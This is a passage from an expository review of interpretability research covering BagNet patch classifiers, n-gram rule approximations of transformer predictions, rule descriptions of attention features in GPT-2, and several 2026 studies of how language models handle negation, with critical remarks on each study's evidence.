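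The BagNet paper also tested whether the networks rely on the same parts of an image as BagNet. The test used BagNet's patch scores to choose 100 small squares, about 13% of the image, and masked them. The table gives the average probability that each network still assigned to its leading class. A lower value means the masked squares mattered more. For comparison, the last column uses DeepLIFT, the best of four methods that choose the squares by inspecting the network itself.

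| Network | Squares chosen by BagNet with 33-pixel patches | Squares chosen by DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.193 | 0.162 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.291 | 0.379 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.393 | 0.479 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.359 | 0.423 |

BagNet had no access to the other networks, but the image squares it identified affected three of them more than the squares DeepLIFT identified. The deeper networks kept more of their confidence after masking than VGG-16 did.

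BagNet and the standard networks had similar accuracies within each class. This is weaker evidence than Geirhos and colleagues' error consistency measure, because similar accuracies don't show whether the models misclassify the same photographs.

Finally, Brendel and Bethge scrambled images with an algorithm that preserves local textures but destroys the overall shape. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find such images much harder to recognise. The algorithm preserves statistics of a network's hidden activity, which may make the scrambled images unusually easy for VGG-16. It doesn't work for ResNets and DenseNets, so there is no comparable result for these more accurate networks.

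Brendel and Bethge suggest that deep networks improved on older feature counting mostly through better fine-tuning, not through a different strategy. Their evidence supports this fairly well for VGG-16 but is less convincing for the deeper networks, whose stronger interactions could partly explain their higher accuracy.

### A constraint is a weaker hypothesis than a rule

BagNet tests whether scoring small patches of an image is good enough to classify it, and it learns how to score them in training. It cannot use the patches' arrangement, and one patch cannot affect how much another counts. Within a patch, the score can depend on how edges and colours fit together, and the network's computation of that score can be as hard to understand as any other deep network's.

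The augmented baseline for reviews is much more specific than BagNet and could be wrong about far more things, because it defines which words are modifiers, which words they affect and how their effects fade. If one of these choices were badly wrong, the baseline's accuracy would probably suffer, so its success is some evidence for all of them.

The phrase model of Zhang and colleagues is the text model most similar to BagNet. Its success on Yelp likewise doesn't explain how a network handles "not".

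A constrained model is more informative when it fails than when it succeeds. If a well-trained BagNet with 17-pixel patches scores seven points lower than one with 33-pixel patches, a hand-written rule that adds up 17-pixel patches is unlikely to match the 33-pixel model, since training could have found that rule too. Success shows what is achievable at a given patch size, and Brendel and Bethge propose using BagNets to measure this for other tasks.

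### Predicting the next word from phrase counts

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) tested how closely simple counts from the training text can reproduce these probabilities.

Each of Nguyen's rules uses up to seven of the most recent tokens. For each token, the rule either keeps it, drops it or replaces it with a wildcard that matches anything. The result is a pattern, and the rule predicts whatever usually follows that pattern in the training text:

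R(t) = (times that token t follows the pattern) / (times that any token follows the pattern)

To predict the word after "the tired dog", one rule looks up exactly that phrase. Another drops "tired" and looks up "the dog". A third replaces "tired" with a wildcard, which combines the counts for "the brown dog", "the furry dog" and all similar phrases. These rules roughly imitate attention, which can also use some tokens and ignore others.

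The main experiments used a transformer with 160 million parameters trained on TinyStories, a 480-million-token collection of children's stories written by GPT-4. Nguyen repeated the experiments with a 1.4-billion-parameter transformer trained on 4.4 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The table shows how often the rule and the transformer had the same top prediction on roughly 20,000 new tokens from each source.

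| Available rules | How Nguyen chose the rule for each prediction | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep, drop or wildcard | Closest to the transformer's output | 78.9% | 67.7% |
| Keep or drop | Closest to the transformer's output | 71.2% | 59.0% |
| Keep an unbroken run of the latest tokens | Closest to the transformer's output | 65.2% | 52.7% |
| Keep the longest recent run found in the training text | Fixed in advance | 56.7% | 43.9% |

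The figures of 78.9% and 67.7% are better understood as approximate upper bounds on how well the rules could do, given an excellent method of choosing between them, than as the scores of a working predictor. For each prediction, Nguyen compared several hundred rules with the transformer's output and used the closest one, which nobody could do without first running the transformer. The bounds are approximate because Nguyen chose rules by their probabilities rather than their top predictions. A different measure of closeness gave 78.0% instead of 78.9% on TinyStories.

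The same procedure would be useless for reviews. If one rule always answers "positive" and another always answers "negative", a researcher who picks whichever rule is closest to the GRU's output for each review will get 100% agreement. A prediction of one token out of tens of thousands is much harder to match by accident, but adding rules still makes an accidental match more likely.

Because of this problem, Nguyen also reports the distance between the two sets of probabilities, which is half the sum of their absolute differences. With one token of context, the best rule's average distance from the transformer was 0.738. With seven tokens it fell to 0.274, compared with 0.466 for the fixed rule. The larger rule set therefore approximates the transformer's probabilities better, but even its best rule puts about 27% of the probability on the wrong tokens.

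A useful control would test how well the same rules fit a target they should not explain. A researcher could take the transformer's output for a different passage that ends in the same word, choose the closest rule again, and measure how much the agreement drops.

The rules also reproduce some of the transformer's mistakes. On TinyStories, the transformer predicted the actual next token 69.6% of the time, but the rules matched its predictions 78.9% of the time. They must therefore have shared the same wrong answer on at least 9% of tokens.

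Nguyen also found that when five transformers trained on the same stories in different orders gave similar predictions for a phrase, one of the rules usually gave a close match, even if the phrase was rare. The rules' agreement with the transformers on TinyStories stayed near 79% as the transformers grew from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The 2025 paper *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* reviews related evidence that recurrent networks and transformers both track phrase probabilities. This evidence includes individual neurons that respond to a few specific phrases.

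Nguyen says the rules describe the transformer but don't explain it, because they don't determine which rule applies when. Nguyen gives the example of a request for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics, which the model can't answer just by looking up phrases.

### Rules for individual attention features

Rules can also describe a small part of a transformer instead of its final output. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) did this for GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. They first used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is called a feature and is active when it contributes to the sum.

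Whether an attention head activates an output feature depends on how much attention each earlier token receives and on whether that token's content pushes the feature up or down. Friedman and colleagues calculated both effects from the head's weights and turned them into rules:

- A skip-gram rule activates a feature when one token follows another at any distance. One feature becomes active at "then" if "If" came earlier.
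- An absence rule prevents this when a third token is present. Another feature becomes active at the "com" of a web address that began with "://", unless "twitter" also appears.
- A counting rule depends on how often a token occurs. One feature tends to be more active when "games" has appeared several times.

The "twitter" rule works because the attention in a head always adds up to 1. At "com", "twitter" gets more attention than "://", which leaves less for "://". Because "://" strongly raises the feature and "twitter" slightly lowers it, the feature loses most of the increase it would get from "://" without any part of the head having to represent "not Twitter".

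To test the skip-gram rules, Friedman and colleagues sampled 100 features from each head. For each feature, half of the test texts activated it strongly and half didn't activate it at all. They ranked up to 10,000 pairs of features for each output feature and predicted that the output feature would be active if the text contained any of the top pairs. Precision is the share of those predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of real activations that the rules predict.

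They report both measures as curves, which depend on how they chose the pairs. Ranking pairs by their estimated influence on a small set of texts gave higher recall with fewer pairs than ranking them by the head's weights, but lower precision. They conclude that around 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of features well. The rules worked less well in higher layers and needed more pairs.

The measured precision is probably too high. The inactive texts were random, so few of them resembled texts that should activate the feature, and even an overly broad rule would produce few false positives. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge this. They also counted a rule that never predicted an activation as having perfect precision. A harder test would use web addresses that differ only in whether "twitter" appears, similar to the contrast sets for reviews.

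Absence rules are common. Friedman and colleagues report in one part of their paper that over a quarter of first-layer features have a suppressing token, and in another part that over a third do. The share grows in higher layers. Between 5% and 25% of texts that matched a skip-gram rule also contained something that suppressed the feature. When they added up to four copies of a suppressing token to the start of a text, the feature's activity fell further with each copy. Someone who reads only the texts that activate a feature most strongly would easily miss the suppression.

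The rules predict only whether a feature is active, not how strongly. They assume that a single feature of each token determines the attention, although a token's position and meaning could have opposite effects on it. They also assume that the features that attract attention also supply the content, which fails if a head finds a token by its position and then copies its meaning. The rules don't cover the feed-forward layers between the attention layers, or how heads interact.

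### What language models do with "not"

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared two possible mechanisms, which they call suppression and construction. Given the prompt "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", a model could start with words for animals and suppress the amphibians, or it could construct a representation of "not an amphibian" that promotes words such as "mammal".

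The two prompts in each of their 648 pairs differed only in the negation. For each pair, they compared the logits of two answers, one correct with the negation and one correct without it. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, gave the right answer the higher logit in 95.2% of the prompts without the negation but only 50.5% of those with it. Adding the negation shifted the logits toward the answer that was correct with it in 97.4% of the pairs. The negation therefore affected the model's output, but in about half of the negated prompts the effect was too small to give the right answer the higher logit.

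Part of the cause lay in the later layers. When Zhou and colleagues stopped the attention heads in those layers from reading other tokens, accuracy on negated prompts rose to 67.8%. They started at whichever layer gave the best result, so this figure may slightly overstate the gain, but all six models they tested improved. This shows that a model can handle "not" internally and lose the benefit elsewhere, a possibility that also came up with the IMDB networks.

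They then traced the mechanism in Llama and in Mistral-7B:

1. Early attention layers copy information about "not" to the phrase it negates. By the fourth layer of the network, a linear classifier could tell from the hidden state at that phrase whether it was negated, with nearly perfect accuracy.
2. Middle layers pass the combined information on to the end of the prompt. Blocking attention there around layer 14 of Llama sharply reduced accuracy.
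3. The output of these middle layers promotes suitable words, such as "solid" for "not gas", and later feed-forward layers strengthen the answer.

To compare the two mechanisms, Zhou and colleagues translated the middle layers' attention output into words and had another language model judge the ten most promoted words in each layer. In over 80% of the prompts, at least one of these words was related to the negated phrase's opposite or alternatives. In over 30%, at least one of the most suppressed words was related to the negated phrase. They conclude that models use both mechanisms but rely more on construction.

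These percentages are a poor measure of relative strength because the test covered nine layers, which gave each prompt about 90 chances to produce one suitable word, and because far more words are related to "not gas" than to "gas". The better evidence for construction is that specific, sensible alternatives appear in the layers the model depends on.

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including recent commercial ones, on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" The models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases where they had answered correctly without the negation. GPT-5.6 Luna did so 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40%. When the models did change their answer, the new one was almost always of the right type, such as another city.

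In Gemma 3-12B, adding the negation moved the hidden state at the end of the prompt in nearly the same direction whatever the question was about. When Yoon and colleagues subtracted this direction, the model returned to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. They also found that, later in the network, the negation made heads that retrieve the original answer less active, while other heads gave more support to the whole category of answers and some neurons promoted particular candidates.

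These candidates depended little on the answer the model had to avoid, unlike the alternatives found by Zhou and colleagues. The same few cities tended to come up for different countries. Both findings may be right, because the tasks differ. "Not a gas" restricts the answer to solids and liquids, while almost any other city is a correct answer to the question about Spain.

Yoon and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to weak suppression of the original answer, but their interventions suggest that promoting an alternative matters more. In the failed cases, removing what the selected heads retrieved about the original answer left 94.9% of the answers unchanged, while doubling the negation's effect on the selected neurons left only 58.6% unchanged. Some of those neurons may also lower the original answer's score, so the comparison doesn't fully separate suppression from promotion.

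Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, traced negation in GPT-2 small to a few heads in the middle layers, mostly layers 4 to 6. Removing these heads changed the model's response to negation, while removing random ones had little effect. What the heads do is less clear. The study scores a sentence pair by

log P(word after the plain text) − log P(word after the negated text)

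and counts a positive score as a failure. But if the word is the correct completion of the plain text, a model that understands "not" should find it less likely after the negation, which gives a positive score. Removing the heads also raised the score on the study's own sentences but lowered it slightly, from 0.762 to 0.755, on a separate benchmark. The results from Al Mofael and colleagues are therefore evidence about where negation has an effect, but not about whether these heads help or hinder it.

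### Whether the decaying-modifier rule carries over

The exponential decay is the most specific part of the rule and has the least support in transformers. It suits a GRU, whose hidden state gradually loses its trace of "not", but attention in a transformer can reach "not" directly from any later token. Training could still produce an effect that weakens with distance, but these studies of negation used short prompts and didn't measure this. To test for it, a researcher could train a transformer on Yelp and give it "not good", "not the good" and longer versions, as with the GRU.

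The line attractor has no direct counterpart either, because a transformer doesn't pass a single hidden state from word to word. A GPT-style model can't revise its hidden state at "good" when "not" comes later, but its final token can attend to both words, so "Good it was not" should be less of a problem for a transformer than for the augmented baseline.

The idea that a modifier temporarily changes how a network responds does carry over to Gemma. In the GRU, "not" pushes the hidden state in a direction that changes the effect of the following words, and negation in Gemma similarly pushes the hidden state at the final token, changing the effect of the following layers. In each network, many examples share one direction, and removing it weakens the effect of negation.

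Some evidence also supports treating negation as addition rather than multiplication. Yoon and colleagues found that models repeat their original answer more often when they are more confident in it. A fixed shift would produce this pattern because it can overturn a weak preference but not a strong one, whereas multiplying the preference by −1 would reverse both.

The distinction between suppression and construction also applies to reviews. Suppression alone can reduce the effect of "bad" to zero, but for "not bad" to count in a restaurant's favour, the network has to add something positive. A review classifier can do this by moving its score along a single scale, whereas a language model has to find a suitable word among thousands.

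### What each study built and matched

The studies differ in how much the researchers specified in advance and in what they compared with the network.

| Study | Built by hand | Learned or fitted | Matched | Which of the four questions it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maheswaranathan and Sussillo | The form of the modifier rule | Word weights, modifier strengths and decay times | Labels | The rule is nearly enough to reach the GRU's score, and separate ablations show that the GRU depends on its modifier subspace |
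| Brendel and Bethge | The patch size and the averaging | The scoring of each patch | Labels, followed by comparisons of logits and errors | The task doesn't need the arrangement of patches, or interactions between them, for 87.6% top-5 accuracy |
| Nguyen | The options to keep, drop or ignore a token's identity | Phrase counts, and the choice of rule for each prediction | Outputs | None fully, though the fixed rule is clearly not enough to reproduce the transformer |
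| Friedman and colleagues | The forms of the rules | Features, and the pairs that make up each rule | Internal features | Partly whether a single head computes the rule |
| Zhou and colleagues | The two hypotheses and the prompts | A direction that separates negated from ordinary phrases | Internal activity, translated into words | The models depend on middle-layer attention, with partial evidence about what it computes |
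| Yoon and colleagues | The questions and answer categories | The shared negation direction, and the selection of heads and neurons | Outputs and internal activity | The models depend on these parts, with partial evidence about what they compute |
| Al Mofael and colleagues | The sentence templates | The ranking of heads | Changes in the probability of a word | GPT-2 depends on a few heads, whose function remains unclear |

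Researchers studying negation in transformers have not yet written the mechanism down as a small model and scored it, the step that made the Yelp study so useful. The account by Yoon and colleagues is simple enough to test this way. A rule could subtract a fixed amount from the original answer's score and add a fixed amount to the score of the category's favourite candidate. In the made-up example below, the rule subtracts 4 from the original answer's score and adds 2 to the score of Paris, the favourite city.

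| Question | Original answer | Best alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is not the capital of Spain?" | Madrid: 5 − 4 = 1 | Paris: 0 + 2 = 2 | Paris, correct |
| The same question, with a more confident model | Madrid: 8 − 4 = 4 | Paris: 0 + 2 = 2 | Madrid, wrong |
| "What is not the capital of France?" | Paris: 5 − 4 + 2 = 3 | Madrid: 0 | Paris, wrong |

The rule produces both kinds of failure that Yoon and colleagues observed. These failures are more common when the model is confident and when its top candidate is also the original answer. A researcher could fit the two amounts on half of the questions and test whether the rule predicts the model's mistakes on the other half. The baseline should predict mistakes from the model's confidence alone, since confidence may already account for many of them.
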